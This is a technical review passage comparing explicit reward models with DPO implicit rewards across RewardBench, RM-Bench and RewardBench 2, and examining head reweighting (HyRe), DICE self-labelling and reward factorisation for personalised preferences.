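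For an implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer, the chosen response is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No". The reference model gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.4 each, and "Sure" and "Never" 0.1 each. Training raises the network's raw score for "Yes" by 1 and lowers the one for "No" by 1, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one:

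| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.76 | +0.64 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.36 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.36 |

Training makes the implicit reward higher for "Yes" than for "No", but doesn't help it rank "Sure" against "Never". An explicit model could rank them correctly if its internal state for "Sure" resembles the one for "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed internal states, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, however long training continues. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if its internal states separate good answers from bad ones.

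With longer responses, the implicit reward can be less accurate than random guessing. Training on a chosen response can lower the score of a paraphrase, because making one wording more likely makes other wordings that fit the same context less likely. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of scorer ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

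This is an extreme test, since the training data contained only eight different responses. The researchers therefore trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data, this time letting training change the whole network. The figures are average accuracies:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
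| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models are much more accurate when the content is familiar but the wording is new. After training on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions, the implicit reward scored close to chance on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, while the explicit models were almost perfect. When the subject changes, the implicit reward does as well or better. Its largest advantage is nearly 10 points, after training on general chat and testing on mathematics and code. The theory predicts no particular advantage for explicit models for such changes, but neither the theory nor the paper explains why the implicit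 reward should do better.

Two further experiments tested whether differences in how the scores are calculated explain the gap. An implicit reward uses the network's internal states throughout the response, not just at the end, and depends on a reference model. Training explicit models on all the intermediate states did not eliminate the gap, and neither did removing the reference model from the implicit reward.

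These results agree only partly with those of Lin and colleagues, although Yong Lin is an author of both papers. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the earlier study found differences of less than 3 points, while the later one found more than 10. In the earlier study, Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback also scored higher in RewardBench's Reasoning category as an explicit model (83.0%) than as an implicit one (71.7%). The two papers use different language models and training settings, which may explain the disagreement. The implicit reward's advantage on unfamiliar subjects is therefore less certain than its weakness on new wording, which a theory and several experiments support.

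At test time, a reward model usually has to score new wordings of fairly familiar kinds of answer. This favours an explicit reward model for most best-of-N systems, unless users' questions are very different from anything in the preference data.

### Newer models and perturbed inputs

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 scoring systems can pick the answer whose style suits the prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses to the same underlying request. The responses differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail, and each is the best of the four for its own prompts. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short formal definition fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long casual explanation fits a request for a talk to teenagers.

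| Model | Scoring method | Pairwise accuracy | Picks the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Guessing | | 50.0 | 25.0 |

The DPO-trained model is only 5 to 6 points above guessing on either measure. The Skywork model's pairwise accuracy is 14.6 points higher, but this lead can't be attributed to the scoring method because the two models also differ in base model and training data. The Tulu reward model is a better comparison because it has the same backbone as the DPO-trained model. Its lead is 7.3 points, half as large. However, the two models may not have been trained on the same preference pairs.

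Language models wrote all the responses and prompts, and the labels reflect the style that each prompt requests. The ranking of scorers might differ for requests from real users. The results still add evidence from a DPO-trained model newer than those on the RewardBench leaderboard, and it also trails explicit reward models.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured changes in confidence rather than accuracy. They altered prompts or responses from RM-Bench in ten ways, such as adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms or translating the responses, and tested whether each of 26 scorers became less confident in the chosen response.

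On the Chat pairs, Tülu 2 DPO 13B had no statistically significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes. Most explicit reward models lost confidence when the responses contained synonyms or appeared in another language. This seems to contradict the finding that implicit rewards are more sensitive to wording. However, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, also trained with DPO, lost confidence under all five changes to the responses, and two of its losses were the largest in the table. A scorer that initially barely favours the chosen response also has little confidence to lose. The models' training data are not matched either, so the comparison is weak evidence against Razin and colleagues.

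### Uses of the implicit reward as a scorer

The main practical argument for the implicit reward is that a developer who has already trained a model with DPO doesn't need to train a separate reward model. However, scoring still requires running two models on every response, and DPO doesn't save computation if the developer only wants a scorer. Lin and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours to train an explicit 2-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and roughly twice that to train a DPO model, which made two passes over the data.

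The implicit reward also provides the scores needed to choose text token by token. According to *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), each token's log-ratio can serve as a reward without extra labels. Other researchers use the implicit reward to prepare training data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the difference between two responses' implicit rewards to measure a pair's difficulty. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) applies a DPO-trained model's implicit reward to preferences in several languages.

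The best-documented use is labelling new pairs for another round of DPO. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, call their method DICE. In each round it works as follows:

1. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores them, with a penalty for length.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
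4. The developer mixes these new pairs with some of the original preference data and runs DPO again.

The length penalty is essential because without it, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. The researchers set the penalty to bring this difference close to zero. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with reference answers and corrects for the judge's preference for length. Two rounds of DICE raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model from 12.7% to 20.7% and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 18.2% to 27.6%. When the researchers instead kept training Zephyr on the original pairs, its win rate was 13.4% after one round and 5.0% after two. DICE's improvement did not continue beyond three rounds.

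Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with an explicit model that had the same base model and training data. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's labels 69.8% of the time and the explicit model 62.4%. An outside reward model with about nine times as much training data reached 65.6%. Zephyr also supplies the implicit reward, so it should assign the wording of these responses unusually high probability. That may be why the result differs from results on other people's datasets.

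The choice of pairs probably helped the implicit reward too. The pairs came from DICE's training set, which contains only the responses that the length-adjusted implicit reward scored highest and lowest. Scorers tend to be most accurate on pairs they separate by a wide margin, and these pairs were not selected using the explicit model's scores. A random sample of Zephyr's responses would have been a fairer test.

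Lin and colleagues used each scorer to label responses in a similar procedure and got the opposite result. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO, which raised its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%, and then ran two more rounds on newly labelled responses. The win rate reached 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. Their procedure had no length penalty and kept the same scorer throughout, whereas DICE updates the implicit reward after each round. Removing the length penalty from DICE's first round cut Zephyr's win rate from 19.0% to 15.9%, so part of the implicit reward's disadvantage in the Gemma experiment may come from uncorrected length bias.

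## How results differ between benchmark categories

The same scorer can be nearly perfect in one RewardBench category and close to guessing in another. Lee and colleagues report category scores for Tülu 2 DPO 70B, scored by its implicit reward, and for the three reward models that they adapted with HyRe:

| Scorer | Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit reward | 97.5 | 60.5 | 84.5 | 74.1 |
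| GRM-Gemma-2B | Unadapted | 89.4 | 75.2 | 84.5 | 88.8 |
| | Uniform ensemble | 88.6 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 89.8 |
| | 10 examples per subset | 90.4 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 92.3 |
| | Oracle weighting | 92.3 | 81.8 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Unadapted | 93.0 | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| | Uniform ensemble | 96.4 | 73.1 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| | 10 examples per subset | 96.4 | 74.7 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
| | Oracle weighting | 98.3 | 83.4 | 96.7 | 94.9 |
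| Skywork 8B | Unadapted | 94.7 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| | Uniform ensemble | 95.0 | 87.2 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| | 10 examples per subset | 95.9 | 89.3 | 93.5 | 97.9 |
| | Oracle weighting | 99.2 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 98.8 |

Tülu 2 DPO 70B beats all three unadapted reward models on Chat and equals GRM-Gemma-2B on Safety. Its low overall score comes mainly from Chat Hard, where it trails them by 15 to 28 points, and Reasoning, where it trails by 15 to 23. The other four DPO-trained models in the comparison follow a similar pattern, scoring 95.0 to 96.6 on Chat and 55.5 to 64.0 on Chat Hard. All five score highest on Chat and lowest on Chat Hard. The three explicit reward models also score lowest on Chat Hard, so DPO alone can't explain the low scores there.

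### Inside the RewardBench categories

The subset results that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024 show more. Their 20 best open models include nine DPO-trained models and eight trained reward models. (The other three are language models prompted to judge.) On Chat Hard as a whole, the two groups average about 61% and 62%, but their averages on the individual subsets are far apart:

| Chat Hard subset | Pairs | Rejected response | DPO-trained | Reward models |
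|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | Rated slightly lower | 70.0 | 81.1 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | Ordinary worse answer | 76.1 | 90.8 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | Answers a similar instruction from the same dataset | 66.9 | 47.6 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | Answers a similar instruction written by GPT-4 | 36.2 | 50.5 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | Unhelpful answer written by GPT-4 | 53.7 | 64.6 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | Written by hand to mislead | 58.0 | 47.8 |

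The DPO-trained models lead by 19 points on Neighbor and trail by 14 on GPTInst, although both subsets test whether a scorer detects an answer to the wrong question. The models differ in base model and training data, so the averages don't isolate the effect of the scoring method. But most of the older reward models did no better than the DPO-trained ones, which suggests that the large Chat Hard gaps in the first table are due more to newer training data than to explicit scoring.

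In Reasoning, Tülu 2 DPO 70B ranks about 92% of the code pairs correctly but only 56.4% of the mathematics pairs. The benchmark weights code and mathematics equally, so the model's score of 74.1 is far from its accuracy on either. StableLM 2 12B, also trained with DPO, gets 91.5% on mathematics, so implicit rewards can do well on those pairs.

The format of the mathematics pairs may affect these results. The chosen solutions are reference answers written by people, while the rejected ones were written by language models. Lambert and colleagues warn that formats in this category might give scorers misleading cues. Two older explicit reward models rank only 4.3% and 8.7% of these pairs correctly. Errors this consistent are hard to explain unless the models respond to some feature, other than correctness, that differs between the two sets of solutions.

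In Safety, two DPO-trained models with similar printed scores can have opposite faults:

| Model | Refusals, dangerous | Refusals, offensive | XSTest Should Refuse | XSTest Should Respond | Do Not Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 | 90.4 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 48.0 | 58.0 | 79.2 | 96.8 | 71.3 |

The Qwen model usually scores a refusal higher, even when the request is harmless, while Zephyr tends to score compliance higher on dangerous and offensive requests. Lambert and colleagues (2024) report Safety scores of 76.3 for Qwen and 74.3 for Zephyr. However, the rule they state, which weights every pair equally, gives 71.2 for Qwen and 76.6 for Zephyr, putting Zephyr ahead. For Tülu 2 DPO 70B, they report 83.9, but the same rule gives 84.5, which is the figure Lee and colleagues use.

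Larger Tülu 2 DPO models improve mostly in Safety. When every pair counts equally, the Safety score rises from 75.3 at 7 billion parameters to 79.5 at 13 billion and 84.5 at 70 billion. Between the smallest and largest models, Chat Hard rises by 4.4 points and Reasoning by 2.3, while Chat stays the same.

The reference model also matters more in some categories than in others. Scoring Tülu 2 DPO 13B without it lowers accuracy by 36.5 points on Safety, 19.0 on Chat Hard and 10.3 on Chat, but raises it by 2.2 on Reasoning. One likely reason for the small change on Reasoning is that the two programs in a code pair often differ by only a token or two, so the reference model's probabilities for them are similar and mostly cancel. For three Qwen chat models, leaving out the reference model raises Chat accuracy by 25 to 36 points. Qwen's documentation doesn't specify which model DPO started from,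 so the models' poor Chat scores may come from using the wrong reference model.

### Where ten labels help

Compared with the uniform ensemble, using ten labels per subset raises the Safety score by 6.3 points on GRM-Gemma-2B and 5.0 points on GRM-Gemma2-2B. The Reasoning score rises by 2.5 and 3.7 points, respectively. The Chat Hard score falls by 0.4 points on GRM-Gemma-2B and rises by 1.6 points on GRM-Gemma2-2B.

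Both 2-billion-parameter models end up scoring lower on Chat Hard than their unadapted versions. One falls from 75.2 to 72.5 and the other from 77.2 to 74.7. Most of the loss comes before any reweighting, when Lee and colleagues replace the original head with 100 new ones. They trained the new heads on UltraFeedback, which may have made the heads score polished answers higher, but they didn't test this. The Skywork model also loses 1.4 points when its head is replaced, but it gains back more than that with ten labels.

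Better weights exist for Chat Hard: oracle weighting, which uses the test labels, reaches 81.8 and 83.4 for the two small models. The best single head, also chosen with the test labels, gets 78.1 and 80.0, more than either unadapted model. Ten examples are often too few to find such a head.

However, part of the oracle's advantage is probably luck. If 100 heads each had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the best of them would score close to 90% on a subset of 46 pairs. Real heads make many of the same errors, so the effect is smaller, but some of the 9-point gap between ten-label and oracle weighting must come from fitting the test pairs.

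On three sets of Safety pairs, a few labels help much more. The next table compares HyRe's usual rule, which counts errors, with a version that uses log loss:

| Subset | Rule | No labels | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | Errors | 58.6 | 60.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 76.5 |
| | Log loss | 58.6 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 62.3 | |
| XSTest Should Respond | Errors | 82.8 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
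| | Log loss | 82.8 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 87.5 | |
| Refusals | Errors | 88.9 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 99.5 |
| | Log loss | 88.9 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 | |

With one label, log loss does at least as well as counting errors. An error count only separates the heads that got the pair right from those that got it wrong, whereas log loss also uses each head's confidence. But log loss gains little from further labels, which Lee and colleagues attribute to rapid overfitting to unusual pairs.

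The gains from counting errors depend on which pairs the user labels. On Do Not Answer, accuracy with ten labels has a standard deviation of 6.3 points when counting errors, compared with 1.7 when using log loss. One user's labels could easily produce an accuracy of 65%, and another's 77%.

Lee and colleagues attribute the error-counting results for Do Not Answer and Refusals to the Skywork model in their comparison with GPT-4o-mini. This is probably a mistake. Given the starting accuracies in the table, a model could score at most about 85 on Safety, even if it ranked every other Safety pair correctly, but the Skywork model's uniform ensemble scores 93.0. The figures fit GRM-Gemma-2B, whose Safety score rises from 83.7 to 90.0. If they come from that model, HyRe beat GPT-4o-mini on these subsets with a 2-billion-parameter reward model rather than an 8-billion-parameter one.

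### Does disagreement between heads predict the gain?

Lee and colleagues argue that reweighting helps most where the heads disagree. As evidence they use the effective number of heads, their entropy-based measure of how many of the 100 heads still carry weight. After 20 examples from each subset, a 2-billion-parameter model had these values:

| Subsets | Effective heads | Disagreement with the ensemble |
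|---|---|---|
| Code, six languages | 61–76 | 13–17% |
| Refusals | 39–58 | 15–18% |
| Mathematics | 38 | 16% |
| AlpacaEval subsets of Chat | 34–36 | 17–20% |
| XSTest and Do Not Answer | 24–31 | 20–23% |
| LLMBar | 22–28 | 21–28% |

Disagreement is the average share of pairs on which a single head ranks the responses differently from the whole ensemble. One head has 24% of the weight on LLMBar Manual, while no head has more than 1.5% on the C++ pairs. Lee and colleagues interpret the low effective numbers of heads on LLMBar as a sign that the method concentrates weight on a few specialist heads, and they state that subsets with low effective numbers gain the most accuracy.

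The Safety results fit this explanation. Do Not Answer and XSTest Should Respond have effective numbers of 26 and 24, and ten labels raise their accuracy by 12.7 and 7.5 points. But Chat Hard gains little or nothing on the small models, even though 92% of its pairs come from LLMBar, which has some of the lowest effective numbers. Reasoning gains more, although its code subsets have the highest effective numbers. Some of that gain may come from mathematics. Disagreement among the heads makes it possible for reweighting to improve accuracy, but it doesn't ensure that a few labels will identify the better heads.

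The effective number is also low when a subset is difficult. Suppose 100 heads are equally accurate and make independent errors, so that none is a specialist. After 20 labels, some heads will have made fewer errors by luck and will get more weight. The effective number is about 77 if each head is wrong on 5% of pairs, 59 at an error rate of 10%, and 28 at 25%. Chance alone could therefore produce a range like the one in the table, so a low effective number isn't enough to prove that HyRe found specialists. This calculation doesn't prove that the LLMBar weights are noise, because real heads share errors and differ in quality.

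The heads' accuracies also vary more on the code subsets, where the best and worst heads differ by 77 to 88 points, than on LLMBar, where they differ by 49 to 71 points. HyRe can easily identify a very bad head from a few labels and remove it while keeping most of the others, but it needs more labels to choose between moderately good heads.

The type of pair probably affects the results too. In Do Not Answer, refusing is always right, so one labelled pair is informative about all the others. In LLMBar, the rejected answer may be irrelevant in one pair and subtly incomplete in the next, and a head that detects one fault may miss the other.

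### Mixing examples from two subsets

Lee and colleagues' test of mixed adaptation examples also included less even mixtures of the mathematics subset and XSTest Should Respond:

| Share of examples from mathematics | Mathematics accuracy | XSTest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| 20% | 96.7 | 88.2 |
| 50% | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| 80% | 99.4 | 86.7 |
| 90% | 99.5 | 85.9 |
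| 100% | 99.7 | 84.2 |

When the share of examples from the target subset rises from zero to 10%, HyRe's accuracy increases by 26.4 of a possible 27.1 points in mathematics, but by only 1.7 of 4.2 points, or about 40%, in XSTest. The paper's summary says that HyRe recovers 97% of the accuracy gain with 10% of examples from the target subset, which is true for mathematics but not for XSTest.

The XSTest estimate is imprecise because the range is only about 4 points, and results on that subset vary by about 3 points between draws of ten examples. Even so, the table doesn't support a general recovery rate of 97%. It supports the narrower conclusion that a few mathematics examples prevent the large loss from adapting only to XSTest, and that no mixture lowers the XSTest result by more than about 4 points.

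### RM-Bench: separating content from style

RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat, the researchers used a long prompt full of examples to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong. The safety category includes harmful requests, for which an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected answers, and harmless requests that sound alarming.

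Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each chosen version with each rejected one gives nine results per prompt. In the three "easy" comparisons, the chosen response has the more elaborate style. In the three "normal" ones, the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones, the rejected response is more elaborate. A scorer based only on style that favored the more elaborate response would get 100% on easy comparisons, 0% on hard ones and 50% overall.

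| Model | Safety | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 87.5 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (DPO) | 78.9 | 78.6 | 52.3 | 49.6 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 85.4 | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |

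The 20 best models in October 2024 scored between 79% and 96% on Safety but between 50% and 59% on Code. Thirteen scored below 50% on hard comparisons. The leading Skywork model, an earlier version of the one that Lee and colleagues adapted, got 28.4% of hard mathematics comparisons and 30.7% of hard code comparisons right.

These code results are very different from those on RewardBench, where Tülu 2 DPO 13B ranks about 86% of the code pairs correctly. A bug is often the only difference between the two programs in a RewardBench pair, whereas the right and wrong programs in RM-Bench are separate attempts by the same model, so they differ in many ways unrelated to correctness.

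The two DPO-trained models in the table have opposite style biases. Tülu 2 DPO 13B is much more accurate when the chosen response is more elaborate than the rejected one, while SOLAR is more accurate when the chosen response is plainer. The same difference appears on RewardBench, where Tülu 2 DPO 13B scores 95.8 on Chat and 58.3 on Chat Hard, while SOLAR scores 81.6 and 68.6. A bias towards elaborate answers helps on Chat, where the better answer usually comes from a stronger model, and hurts on Chat Hard, where the rejected answer is often more polished.

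RM-Bench also shows a limit of reweighting. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, so a user who dislikes long answers could in principle put less weight on verbosity. But Liu, Yao and colleagues found that the correctness scores clearly separated chosen from rejected responses only in Safety. In mathematics and code the scores overlapped heavily, so putting more weight on correctness would not reliably rank the right answer above the wrong one.

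### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues divided RewardBench 2 into six categories, and all but Ties use the format of one correct response among four. Their list of top models from June 2025 includes 17 explicit reward models, among them the Skywork 8B v0.2 model that Lee and colleagues adapted:

| Category | Prompts | What the scorer must recognise | Range of 17 models | Skywork 8B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
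| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors | 62.7–81.3 | 69.7 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | The answer that obeys an exact constraint | 35.0–45.0 | 40.6 |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution | 57.9–70.5 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 450 | The appropriate full or partial refusal | 82.2–96.9 | 94.2 |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on the question | 76.6–97.6 | 94.1 |
| Ties | 102 | All the correct answers, without a strong preference among them | 60.6–88.3 | 71.7 |

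Precise Instruction Following is by far the weakest category. A typical constraint is to answer without using the letter u. For each prompt, all four responses come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar, and a program checks which one satisfies the constraint. Some language models prompted as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash (55.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54.4%), do better than any of the 17 reward models. When a program can check the constraint, a best-of-N system should use the program instead of a reward model.

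The best reward models score above 90% on Focus and Safety. Like LLMBar, Focus uses answers to a slightly altered prompt as the rejected responses. Many models from early 2024 did little better than guessing on this kind of task, but it had become fairly easy by mid-2025. The Safety scores need more caution because each item has one correct refusal and three responses that comply, so a scorer that always favoured refusals would do very well. Unlike XSTest Should Respond, this category can't detect a bias towards refusing harmless requests.

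In the Ties category, a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. The Ties score credits a model for ranking every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the gaps among the correct ones. A reward model that scores red 2.0, green 1.0 and brown 0.8 does the first but not the second, because red's lead over green is much larger than green's lead over brown. These gaps matter for soft best-of-N, which uses the size of score differences as well as the order of the scores.

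Training data has a large effect on these profiles. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets, one from the Tülu 3 project and one from Skywork:

| Training data | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| Skywork | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Both | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

Combining the datasets keeps most of the advantages of each. The base model matters more in Math, where a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and trained on both datasets scores 71.6, which is 10 points above the equivalent Llama 8B model and slightly above the Llama 70B one. Fixing a weakness in one category may therefore require different training data or another base model, which reweighting the existing heads can't provide.

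### Small subsets and different averages

Many category differences come from only a few pairs. Tülu 2 DPO 70B scores 85.7 on MT-Bench Easy by ranking 24 of 28 pairs correctly, and one more correct pair would add 3.6 points. On LLMBar Manual it ranks 29 of 46 correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 77%. The adapted GRM-Gemma2-2B drops 2.5 points on Chat Hard, or about 11 of 456 pairs. That could be chance, although GRM-Gemma-2B's similar drop makes a real loss more likely.

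Repeating HyRe with different adaptation examples doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few test pairs. The margins of error in Lee and colleagues' tests of temperature and ensemble size reflect only how results vary with the choice of adaptation examples, so they understate the uncertainty about performance on new requests. On MT-Bench Easy, ten adaptation examples also use up more than a third of the subset.

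The choice of average can change a ranking even when every subset score stays the same. Using Lambert and colleagues' subset results, the two best DPO-trained models in HyRe's leaderboard comparison have these overall scores:

| What counts equally | StableLM 2 12B | Tülu 2 DPO 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The four categories (with code and mathematics equal) | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| All 2,985 pairs | 81.9 | 80.6 |
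| The 23 subsets | 79.6 | 80.8 |

Tülu 2 DPO 70B moves ahead when subsets count equally, mainly because its weak mathematics result then counts for 1/23 of the score instead of 1/8.

RewardBench 2 weights its six categories equally in the overall score, so one Precise Instruction Following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 77.2 overall, ahead of the best explicit reward model on the list, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, at 76.7. If every prompt counted equally, the reward model would lead by 83.0 to 78.9.

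## Tests of adaptation to individual users and conflicting preferences

Each pair in RewardBench and RM-Bench has one label, which is meant to hold for everyone. When two people prefer different answers to the same question, a reward model that ranks the answers the same way for everyone must be wrong for one of them.

### Why one averaged reward model fails

Suppose 60% of users prefer the short answer about Catalonia and 40% prefer the long one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the short answer's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% predicted probability that a user prefers the short answer. This probability is correct for a user drawn at random, but the ranking is wrong for 40% of users. More labels don't help, because no single ranking can be right for more than 60% of users, or 50% if they split evenly.

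The average also doesn't show why preferences are split. Lee and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model can describe either a population of people who each make firm choices or one person who chooses at random. A 60% probability of preferring the short answer could mean that every user is unsure and would pick it six times out of ten, or that 60% of users always pick it and the rest never do. Adapting to individuals raises accuracy only in the second case, so the possible gain depends on how much users disagree with each other.

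### Head reweighting against fine-tuning and prompting

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Lee and colleagues adapted a 2-billion-parameter reward model to each part with HyRe, which gives more weight to the heads that make fewer errors on a few labelled pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on the full training set of each part.

| Model | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs |
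|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on helpful | 73.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless | 32.1 | 73.3 |
| Unadapted reward model | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| Uniform ensemble | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| HyRe, adapted to helpful | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| HyRe, adapted to harmless | 64.2 | 57.7 |

The two goals conflict strongly. The model fine-tuned on helpfulness scores the rejected response higher in about 67% of the harmless pairs. HyRe avoids this failure but adapts much less. It gains only 0.4 points over the unadapted model on helpfulness and 5.5 points on harmlessness, where it remains 15.6 points below fine-tuning.

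When HyRe adapts to helpfulness, it keeps or slightly improves accuracy on harmlessness. When it adapts to harmlessness, accuracy on helpful pairs falls 2.1 points below the uniform ensemble and 3.8 points below the unadapted model. Lee and colleagues' claim that HyRe keeps or slightly improves accuracy on the goal it isn't adapting to is therefore true only when it adapts to helpfulness.

They also cite this table as evidence that reweighting beats fine-tuning when labels are scarce, but the fine-tuned models had plenty of labels and did better on the goals they were tuned for. A better test gave both methods the same few examples from Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue images. HyRe was more accurate with four or eight examples, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew to 32.

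HyRe's advantage over prompting is steadier. On Do Not Answer, HyRe scored 71.3% with ten examples, while prompted GPT-4o-mini scored 68.7% with 20 and 67.0% with 80. Llama 3.1 8B was erratic when prompted the same way, and more labels could make it a much worse judge. On the Refusals pairs, it scored 82.4% with one example, 72.2% with ten, 44.4% with 20 and 79.0% with 40.

The paper's abstract reports a 20% improvement in accuracy across 32 tasks. Seventeen of these come from RewardBench and HH-RLHF, where most gains were a few points. If the figure is an average, much of the improvement must come from the other 15 tasks, which use simulated users. Five simulate readers with different levels of education, and ten simulate personas from the synthetic dataset PERSONA.

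### Weighted sums of learned base rewards

HyRe's heads all learn from the same pooled labels, and nothing in training tells them which labels came from the same person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use that information. Their method, PReF, models a user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base rewards:

r_user(x, y) = Σ_j λ_j φ_j(x, y)

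All users share the base rewards φ_j, but each user has their own weights λ_j. Suppose that one base reward measures brevity and another formality. A short, casual answer has hypothetical scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on them, and a long, formal answer has 0.2 and 0.8. For a user with weights of 1 and −0.5, the casual answer gets the higher reward, 0.85 versus −0.20. For a user with weights of −0.3 and 1, the formal answer does, with 0.74 versus −0.17. Unlike HyRe's weights, these can be negative, so a quality that raises an answer's reward for one user can lower it for another.

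The researchers learn the base rewards from the training labels, so nobody has to name them in advance. They arrange the labels in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair, then get starting values from singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table. From there, they fit the base rewards and all the users' weights together with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty on large weights. Results varied much more between training runs without the decomposition and the penalty.

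The base rewards stay fixed for a new user, so finding that user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns. For each question, PReF picks the pair of responses on which the predictions of the weights still plausible for this user differ most. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The main test used simulated users. The researchers defined seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite traits, and gave every user two traits, which makes 84 possible users. A language model played each user and labelled 100 pairs. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five labels from a new user, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. An earlier method, variational preference learning (VPL), which compresses a user's labels into a learned code, scored 78%, 80% and 80%. (The paper describes these figures as win rates in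 one place and as a measure of ranking quality in another.)

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the person's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that the whole system improved on the default answers, but weaker evidence that personalisation itself helped, because some changes might have pleased everyone. A comparison with answers tailored to a different volunteer would have separated the two effects.

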